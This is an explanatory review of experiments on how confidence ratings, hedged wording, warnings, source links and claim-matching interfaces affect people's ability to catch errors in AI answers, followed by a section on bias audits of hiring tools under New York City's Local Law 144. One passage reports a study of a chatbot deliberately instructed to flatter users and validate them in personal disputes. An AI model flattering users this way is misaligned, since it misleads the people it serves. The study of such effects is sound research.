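Prompting people to check a text can help even when the prompts don't suggest where the errors are. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) tested a tool that prompts readers to verify a text line by line, without giving a verdict on any line. In a study of 16 people, the tool significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, but it took more time and mental effort than tools in which another AI model gives a judgement. The improvement must have come from the readers' own checking, and a well-placed mark could reduce the time and effort this takes by showing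 them where to start.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how well the marks located errors and in what readers could learn by checking.

| Experiment | Quality of the marks | Means of checking | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Accurate by design | Source text on screen | Not measured |
| Do and Geyer | Made by human checkers | Wikipedia page | No clear effect of highlighting |
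| Villavicencio and colleagues | Not measured | Links and web search | No clear effect |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Red on most planted errors | Asking again, with correct data | Large gain on the hard task |
| Kamei and colleagues | Caught every error, with few false alarms | Source documents | Gain of 6 to 9 points |

Marks can improve judgement only if they separate true claims from false ones. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. This was far better than the detectors in *SHAM-Bench* did on ordinary AI output, but the task was easier because the errors were planted and GPT-5 had also written the answers. When the researchers later reversed the labels on half of a further set of answers, quiz accuracy was 79% for the answers with reversed labels and 90% for the rest. The gap suggests that people follow wrong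 marks as well as right ones, though its size is uncertain because the two halves contained different questions.

We don't know how well the marks in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers deliberately used uncertainty estimates as current models produce them, and these are often overconfident. We therefore can't tell whether participants failed to use helpful marks or were sensible not to let uninformative ones change their decisions. Researchers could find out by calculating the score of an imaginary reader who made the best possible use of the marks, as Guo and colleagues propose.

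Do and Geyer's experiment shows that accurate marks are not enough either. There may have been too many of them. The biographies had about 15 false facts in roughly 150 words, so much of the text was orange. Kamei and colleagues planted at most two errors in each answer, and Spatharioti and colleagues' participants needed only four measurements, any of which could decide the choice. A mark stands out more when there are few others and when it falls on the fact the reader needs. No experiment has varied only the number of marks, so this explanation remains a guess.

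For a mark to help, users must also be able to find the right answer by checking. Asking again about a car's cargo space produced the right figure, but searching the web about a difficult medical question often did not help. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

The benefit of marks depends on both how accurate they are and how often checking exposes a false claim. The earlier detector flags 14 of 20 false claims and 8 of 80 true ones, so rejecting every flagged claim and accepting the rest gives 86 correct decisions. Suppose instead that the reader checks each flagged claim and rejects only the claims found to be false. If a check exposes a false claim with probability *s*, the reader makes 80 + 14*s* correct decisions on average, or 94 if checks always work. Checking beats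 rejecting every flagged claim when *s* is above about 43%.

More generally, suppose a share *q* of flagged claims is false and checking exposes a share *s* of those false claims. Checking is then better than rejecting every flagged claim when *s* is greater than 2 − 1/*q*. This assumes that accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, and it ignores the time checking takes. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, 85% of the claims GPT-5 marked were false, so checks would have to expose at least 82% of the false claims to beat rejecting everything marked. About half of the claims the medical checker flagged were false, so rejecting them all would be no better than accepting them all, and even an unreliable check would be an improvement.

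The best response to an orange mark can therefore differ within a single answer. The tenant can open the statute to check whether the cited section exists. But exceptions elsewhere in the law may determine whether sixty days applies to this tenancy, and a tenant who searches for them may still be unsure whether the period is right.

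## Do confidence ratings, general warnings and source links work better?

Marking the doubtful words in an answer requires a detector that can find them. Without one, designers can attach a cue to the whole answer, such as a confidence rating, a general warning or a source link. These cues are simpler to build and read, but users still have to work out which part of the answer to doubt. A confidence rating can at least vary between answers, whereas a general warning is the same under every answer and so can't indicate which ones are wrong. A source link mainly helps people who open it.

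### Confidence ratings

The largest experiment on such cues found that they barely changed trust. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly one screenshot each of a chatbot conversation. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of the drug of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

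A control group saw only the answer. The other participants saw it with one of five indicators:

- a label reading "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as one stating that plant experts agree.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

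Before participants learned whether an answer was correct, they could hardly tell the difference, rating correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. The type of indicator accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust (a partial eta squared of .003). Trust was slightly higher with labels and source icons than with percentages, but no indicator differed significantly from having none. After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator made no detectable difference, while trust was 1.94 standard deviations higher after a correct answer than after a wrong one.

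These averages combine high and low ratings, which should push trust in opposite directions. Warren and colleagues also analysed them separately, using only the participants who saw some expression of confidence. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, and so did the answer being correct. The two effects did not interact significantly, so a high rating made wrong answers more believable by about as much as it did right ones.

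That was a reasonable response to a single rating from an unfamiliar chatbot, but the ratings in this experiment were useless because the researchers assigned them regardless of whether the answer was correct. If the two effects simply add up, ratings that were always right would double the gap between correct and incorrect answers, from about 0.15 points to 0.3, and ratings that were always wrong would close it. Even the doubled gap is only about a third of a standard deviation, so people would still believe many wrong answers.

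In practice, confidence ratings may hardly vary. One model in Sánchez's tests was so overconfident that a chatbot showing its ratings would display "high confidence" every time, and users could not tell from the ratings which answers to doubt.

High ratings may also make people lose more trust in a chatbot when they discover an error. On average, trust fell by 1.42 points when participants learned that an answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. Across all answers, it fell more after a high rating (0.57 points) than after a low one (0.41). Warren and colleagues compare this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose trust in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake, and suggest that cautious ratings may be preferable. Part of the difference may simply be that people generally had more trust to lose after a high rating. Cautious ratings could also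 protect a chatbot's reputation without helping anyone choose between its answers, for example if every answer were rated "low confidence".

The effects may have been small because participants judged one static screenshot, could not open the sources and had no decision to make. Someone about to take the drug might pay closer attention to a rating of 30%. The researchers report that indicators seemed to work less well for the medical question, although this difference was not statistically significant in the accuracy ratings.

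### What "85% confident" means

Even an accurate rating can mislead people who don't know what it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI every week or every day, and found several readings of a percentage:

- the chance that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the system has already checked its work.

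Several interviewees switched between readings during the same conversation.

The readings call for different behaviour. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and has a rating of 85%. On the first reading, 85 of every 100 such answers are entirely right, and the tenant may reasonably accept this one if little depends on it. On the second, every such answer contains about three false claims, and the tenant should look for them. On the third, the rating measures how closely the answer follows a source, which may itself be wrong or come from another state. The fourth reading discourages checking altogether, and one interviewee explained that high confidence would mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

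Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. In the later experiment, however, percentages produced the least initial trust. The two findings are compatible, because people can value a precise figure and still be put off by the chance of error it implies. A rating of "85%" implies a 15% chance of error, which the label "high confidence" doesn't specify.

Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a rating represents and what evidence it comes from. This would help most where people use a rating to decide how much to check. One interviewee wanted a rating to judge "how much research I should put in myself". The experiment did not test whether an explanation would work, because its "Learn more" text was part of a screenshot and nobody could open it.

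### Uncertainty in the chatbot's own words

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, where it is harder to overlook than in a small label. The wording has a large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on a model's answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Every reported rate is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences could be due to chance. However, chance is unlikely to explain the 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". A developer who treats those two phrases as interchangeable might lead some users to accept far more answers than others.

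Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of doubt in AI answers. They asked 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, four right and four wrong, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For two of these groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt. One group saw first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could follow the links or search the web.

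The table gives the paper's model-based estimates. Half of the answers were right, so discrimination follows from accuracy.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | about 28 points |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | about 36 points |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | about 46 points |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not applicable |

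Doubt expressed in the first person significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came from participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording shifted both measures in the same direction, but not significantly. The difference between the two wordings is less certain than the table suggests, because people in the impersonal group also agreed with fewer of the answers that expressed doubt (71%) than of the others (85%).

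The gain is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrase gave no clue about which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group did about equally well with and without it, getting 75.7% of the questions right when the answer expressed doubt and 73.6% when it did not. The group that never saw any doubt got 63.9% right.

The most likely explanation is that seeing a few hedged answers made people more careful with all the answers. Participants reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, and some wrote that the doubt had prompted them to check. But the group as a whole spent no more time on the questions than the group that saw no hedged answers, nor did it report significantly more searching, so the explanation remains unproven. If it is right, the phrase worked as a general prompt to check, and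 phrases that matched real uncertainty could work even better.

The group without AI did as well as the best AI group and finished faster than the group that saw AI answers with no expressed uncertainty. This is weak evidence about more accurate search engines, because the one tested was wrong half the time. That error rate also explains why checking helped so much. If 95% of the answers had been right, the same caution would have taken nearly as much time and caught far fewer errors.

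People who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt. The two groups held similar beliefs about its competence and honesty. A company that optimised its chatbot for repeat use might therefore remove expressions of doubt, even though they led users to more correct answers.

### General warnings

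Expressed doubt can vary from answer to answer, but the disclaimer under many chatbots stays the same. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs. Their 400 American participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

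One group saw plain advice. A second saw a disclaimer at the end of each piece of advice that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth received an argument that implied the answer, which people had to work out themselves.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

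| Advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three designs made people less likely to follow bad advice. Highlights and implied answers also seem to have made them less likely to follow good advice, although those drops were not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice, and only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio.

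The evidence that a disclaimer is the best of the three is weak. Its result was only just significant (*p* = .04) and rests on two questions, and the experiment made many comparisons. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On the jars, no design significantly improved the balance. When the researchers counted people as following advice only if they moved more than halfway towards it, those who had to finish the calculation themselves followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time. People given plain advice followed good advice 80% of the time and bad advice 61% of the time.

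If the disclaimer did help on the logic questions, it must have changed what readers did after seeing it, because the same words followed good and bad advice. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so someone who stops to think can find the flaw in a bad argument. A photograph of a jar gives readers much less to reason from. The tenant's question is more like the jar, because the tenant can't work out the notice period in a housing statute just by thinking about it.

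Participants in the experiment also reported how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, because members who took the advice gained less confidence when it was bad. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working over months of use, because people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded.

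*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who read that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less inclined to take its diagnostic advice than students who saw no warning. The review distinguishes between whether a warning makes people suspect an error, check the answer, or stop relying on it. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, while few measured suspicion directly. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear whether people ignored it or believed it but had no practical way to act on it.

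The review found it more promising to describe where a system tends to fail. Across three kinds of task, these descriptions improved people's error checking and their ability to rely on the system when it was right and not when it was wrong. For the tenant, "this chatbot often gets section numbers wrong" would be more useful than "this chatbot can make mistakes", because the tenant would know what to look up. The developer would first have to find out where the chatbot fails, and then update the message when the model changed.

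### A warning about flattery

Some AI advice contains no factual error for a warning to point out. For example, a sycophantic chatbot, which flatters its users and agrees with them, may encourage someone to think they were right in a quarrel. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a dispute from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

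Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a control group saw none. One group read only that the chatbot was AI. The second also read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third read both statements and was told that this behavior had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they had been, how willing they were to apologise or make amends, or how understood and cared for they felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, which a factual warning does not change.

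They conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The evidence for such a sharp contrast is weaker than the paper's title implies. The stronger warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant (*p* = .011, compared with *p* = .11), but two effects so close in size may not differ. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on people's belief that they were right runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so a small benefit is possible. The experiment rules out a large benefit and doesn't support the idea that a banner makes a flattering chatbot safe to consult.

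The study also can't show whether warnings improve judgement. Every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot, and some of them may have been in the right. A test of judgement would need disputes where outsiders agreed who was at fault, and a second chatbot that gave balanced advice.

### A link that nobody opens

A source link may suggest to people that evidence exists, whether the answer is right or wrong. The link can reveal an error only if they open it and check whether the evidence supports the answer.

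Ding, Facciani and colleagues came close to measuring the two separately in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which appeared with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw random links from other participants' questions. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, and the software recorded each time they did.

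People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones and seemingly only when people didn't check them. People checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

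The statistical test of the number of citations makes the results look more certain than they are, because it counted about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten. People also chose which answers to check, so lower trust after checking could mean that the check exposed a bad link or that sceptical people check more. Pointing at a link to see its address is a much weaker check than reading the page. The experiment shows that citations raised trust, but it did not record whether the answers were right, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

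People also overstate how much they read. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, participants opened a link for 31% to 35% of the answers, depending on the group, but said they used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. A questionnaire alone would therefore have greatly overstated how often they checked. Some may have counted reading the titles in the list. One wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

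A simple calculation shows how much the effect of source links depends on whether users open them. Suppose a user accepts 90% of answers, right or wrong, when there is no link, and 95% when there is a link but the user doesn't open it. Suppose also that a user who opens the link accepts every right answer and rejects 70% of the wrong ones.

| Share of links opened | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
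|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 10% | 95.5% | 88.5% | 7 points |
| 50% | 97.5% | 62.5% | 35 points |

If people open a share *c* of links, and opening one exposes a share *s* of wrong answers, discrimination is *c* × *s*. In this example, users have to open about 8% of the links for the links to stop doing net harm. If they open fewer, the reassurance of the unopened links leads them to accept more wrong answers than they would with no links. The calculation assumes that people open links equally often under right and wrong answers. Links would work better if doubt led people to open more of those under wrong answers, which a rating or a hedge might encourage. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people viewed the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others, but the pilot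 had only six participants.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Source links can improve judgement when people have a reason to use them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from a fictional AI model. Each participant saw a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The explanations and links came from ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, so they had the flaws of real AI output.

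Explanations led participants to rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Source links increased reliance on correct answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Links therefore helped participants distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants' opinions did not reflect this difference between the two features, since both made them more confident in their own answers, improved their ratings of how well the model justified its answer, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question.

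This result seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which random links raised trust, but the tasks differed. Ding's participants asked whatever they liked and only had to rate their trust, so they had little reason to check. Kim and colleagues' participants had to find the right answer to a question, and the links led to material that could help. Someone using a chatbot to settle a bet is more like Ding's participants, while the tenant, who could lose a dispute over the notice period, is more like Kim's.

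Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it did not, or when there was no explanation. An answer about rent would contradict itself, for example, if it gave sixty days in one paragraph and ninety in the next. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in only 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. They suggest that a chatbot could search its own answers for contradictions and point them out. But a more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, so readers would have fewer such clues to the errors that remained.

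### Showing the evidence for each claim

If people seldom open links, designers can show them the evidence directly. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that matches individual claims in an AI answer with claims in its source papers. It shows which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out. Ordinary citations can't reveal omissions because they only accompany what the answer includes.

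The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on part of an answer. PaperTrail lowered trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but people did not edit more with it. They left about 75% of the text unchanged, compared with 73% with the simpler interface, and the difference was not significant.

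PaperTrail lowered trust without a detectable change in reliance, but it may still have improved judgement. The researchers counted how many words people changed but didn't check whether the changes corrected errors, so removing one false claim would score almost the same as replacing one adjective. The experiment also didn't establish how much of each draft needed changing, so the lower trust might have been justified or excessive.

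The participants' comments suggest a practical reason why doubt did not lead to more editing. They had about 20 minutes for each draft, the system responded slowly, and they rated PaperTrail harder to use than the simpler interface. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. Researchers with a deadline often work under similar pressure, so a more detailed display may help them only if it also saves time.

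Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred something simpler, a short extract from the source next to the claim it supported. Interviewees admitted they would often skip a link when in a hurry, and some had followed links to pages that did not exist. The tenant could compare a quoted sentence from the statute with "sixty days" in seconds, but the quotation would not show an exception in another section.

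## What does a bias audit measure, and what can a user conclude from it?

A bias audit describes hundreds or thousands of outputs taken together. A job applicant can learn from an audit whether a hiring tool selected women less often than men, but not whether it was right to reject a particular person. Even the group result depends on which rates the auditor chose to compare.

### What an audit compares

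The simplest comparison is between selection rates, the share of each group's applicants whom the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If every group has the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the tool meets the standard called demographic parity. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that the tool may disadvantage that group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses this test but describes it as "merely a rule of thumb".

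An auditor can also compare error rates. Equal opportunity requires the tool to select the same share of qualified applicants from each group. Equalised odds also requires it to select the same share of unqualified applicants from each. Another test is whether applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. If 70% of the men who score 8 out of 10 are qualified, then 70% of the women with that score should be too.

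Suppose a tool assesses 200 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 100 are qualified and the tool selects 80 of them. In group B, 75 are qualified and it selects 60 of them. It selects no unqualified applicants.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 0% | 0% |
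| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 100% | 100% |
| Share of rejected applicants who are qualified | 17% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 92.5% |

The impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The tool still meets both error-rate standards, because it selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups and also selects unqualified people at the same rate in both groups. Selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to, but rejected applicants are more likely to be qualified if they are from group A.

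The tests give different results because the share of applicants who are qualified differs between the groups. If a share *b* of a group is qualified, and the tool selects a share *t* of qualified applicants and *f* of unqualified ones, the group's selection rate is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* is not, the selection rates differ, unless the tool selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate (*t* = *f*). Selecting four more qualified people from group B would raise the impact ratio to 0.8, but the tool would then select 85% of group B's qualified applicants and 80% of group A's.

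A tool can also pass the four-fifths rule while treating one group badly. Suppose it selects the same 80 qualified people from group A but picks 80 people from group B at random. The impact ratio is 1, but on average the tool selects only 30 of group B's 75 qualified applicants. That is 40%, half the rate for qualified applicants in group A.

Error rates are also an imperfect test, because they depend on who counts as qualified. If that is based on the judgements of past managers who underrated group B, a tool can reproduce those judgements and still have equal error rates. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute over criminal justice data in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested. Some of that difference may reflect how the police operate. Selection rates are easier to measure, because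 an auditor needs only the tool's decisions and the applicants' groups, whereas employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job.

A low impact ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Federal guidelines describe how employers can show that a selection procedure with unequal results is still job-related and necessary for the business. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules on this, and the National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026.

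### One person's result

In the first example, the tool rejects 260 people, 35 of whom are qualified. Reading the impact ratio would not help any of the 260 work out whether they are among the 35.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes auditing individual decisions with a counterfactual test, which checks whether a decision would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. The paper recommends sending flagged decisions to a human reviewer, because acting on them automatically could harm applicants when the detector is wrong. Unlike a group ratio, a flag applies to a specific decision, so it could help a recruiter choose which rejections to look at again. But the test detects only errors that depend on an applicant's group, so it would miss qualified people rejected because the tool misread everyone's employment dates.

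### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-known public audits come from Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the audit to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not require error rates.

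The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other employment laws still apply. "Audited under Local Law 144" therefore means that someone measured the tool's results, and readers have to check the figures to learn whether those results were good.

The figures are hard to find, and the city keeps no public collection of audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the project, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits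 for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have posted the report where it is hard to find, or may have decided that the law does not apply. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Two employers could use identical software and only one need an audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty, since researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

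Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day per violation, but a damaging audit could help someone bring a much more expensive lawsuit. Published audits may therefore show better results than audits of all the tools in general use would.

### How far to trust the published ratios

A correct impact ratio can still be misleading. Some tools score candidates and leave the employer to set the cut-off. For these tools, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) of Holistic AI, which sells such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply and half of each group scores above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to group A. The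 impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 sees nobody from group B.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the two-group example, suppose 40 more people applied without stating their group. If they all belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's selection rate would be 60 out of 240 and its impact ratio would be 0.63 instead of 0.75. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for real audits and found that 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the people with missing data resembled the other applicants in sex and race, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

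Another problem is that one decision can move a small group across the four-fifths line. If the highest selection rate is 40% and a group has 20 applicants, selecting six of them gives a ratio of 0.75, and selecting seven gives 0.88. An audit can also include more than 20 ratios, because it covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and their combinations. In the early reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the ratios exceeded 0.8, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The number of ratios per audit helps explain the difference. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one that did.

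The data might not come from the employer that posts the audit. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much came from each. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found that in at least one case the test data were scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people.

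The law also leaves open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The choice can greatly change the result. If a tool and a later interview each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for the same group, both are above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, but their combined ratio is 0.72.

Short public claims about audits leave out these details. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a tool a failing result. Such claims matter because mentioning an audit can make applicants trust an employer more, as Xiong and Kim found in *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*. Readers would learn even less about what the auditor compared from a seal that combines fairness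 with other qualities.

### Auditing a chatbot

An auditor can count the decisions or scores that a hiring tool produces, but a chatbot produces text, so the auditor must first decide what to ask and how to compare the answers. Even the law is often vague about what it means to audit an AI system, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

An auditor can use a chatbot as a hiring tool and ask it to rate CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, then compare the average ratings for different names. Open-ended advice is harder to audit because a person or another AI model has to grade each answer for qualities such as accuracy or encouragement, and the grader may also be biased.

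Random variation can also look like bias. The chatbot described earlier answered "sixty days" six times out of ten, "thirty days" three times and "ninety days" once. If it answers everyone in those proportions, two tenants who ask the same question will get different notice periods 54% of the time. An auditor who changed the name and asked once more could easily mistake such a difference for unequal treatment. Asking many times under each name would show whether the proportions differed.

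The result would still apply only to the kinds of question in the test. The "tested for bias" badge under the tenant's answer might be based entirely on CV ratings, which would not show how the chatbot advises different groups of tenants. The badge would have to name the task, the groups and the measure for the tenant to know what had been tested.

### Do readers understand fairness measures?

Publishing an impact ratio helps only readers who know what it means. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested how well 349 American adults understood fairness rules. Each participant read about a hiring manager who had to follow one rule, explained in plain language with pictures. The rule required equal selection rates, equal rates of one type of error, or equal rates of both types. Participants then answered questions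 such as whether the rule always allowed the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

The average score was 53%. Someone guessing would have got nearly half the questions right, because seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers. Most people agreed that they were confident about applying the rule, but their confidence was unrelated to their scores. A smaller first study of 147 people, which tested only equal selection rates, did find a relationship between confidence and scores.

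Participants had the most difficulty with the rule about qualified applicants who did not receive an offer. They scored 11 percentage points lower on it than on the rule about equal selection rates, and several wrote that they didn't understand why an employer would turn down qualified people. The tool in the two-group example does well on this measure because it rejects 20% of qualified applicants in each group. Many readers might therefore understand the ratio of 0.75 but not the equal rejection rates that put it in context. The questions about this rule were also the least consistent with one another, so the test itself may explain some of the difficulty.

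People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school. Saha and colleagues worry that the people most exposed to unfair automated decisions may be the least able to challenge them. People who disliked the rule they read about tended to understand it slightly better, so public approval of a fairness measure is weak evidence that the public understands it.

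Understanding a measure is different from agreeing with it. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) found that equal selection rates came closest to people's own judgements of fairness, but that people put accuracy ahead of equality when the stakes were high. Tong and colleagues examined what happens when people have reason to think that the groups differ. Their 85 participants considered an AI system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". They first read how accurate a separate model was for each group, and in some cases how much training data each group had. They then rated the fairness of three versions of a combined system. For example, if the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, the combined system might be:

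- 88% accurate for both groups
- 83% accurate for both groups
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the version that kept the difference. This is strange, because the equal-accuracy version was just as good for Race A and better for Race B. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original figures as a reference point. The preference was also weak, and in at least some of the comparisons it was not statistically significant.

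Participants' views of what was fair also seemed to depend on what they thought caused the gap. When one group had worse results despite having more training data, participants generally rated keeping the gap as fairest, perhaps because they concluded that that group's cases were harder to diagnose. Participants showed no clear preference when the group with better results also had more data.

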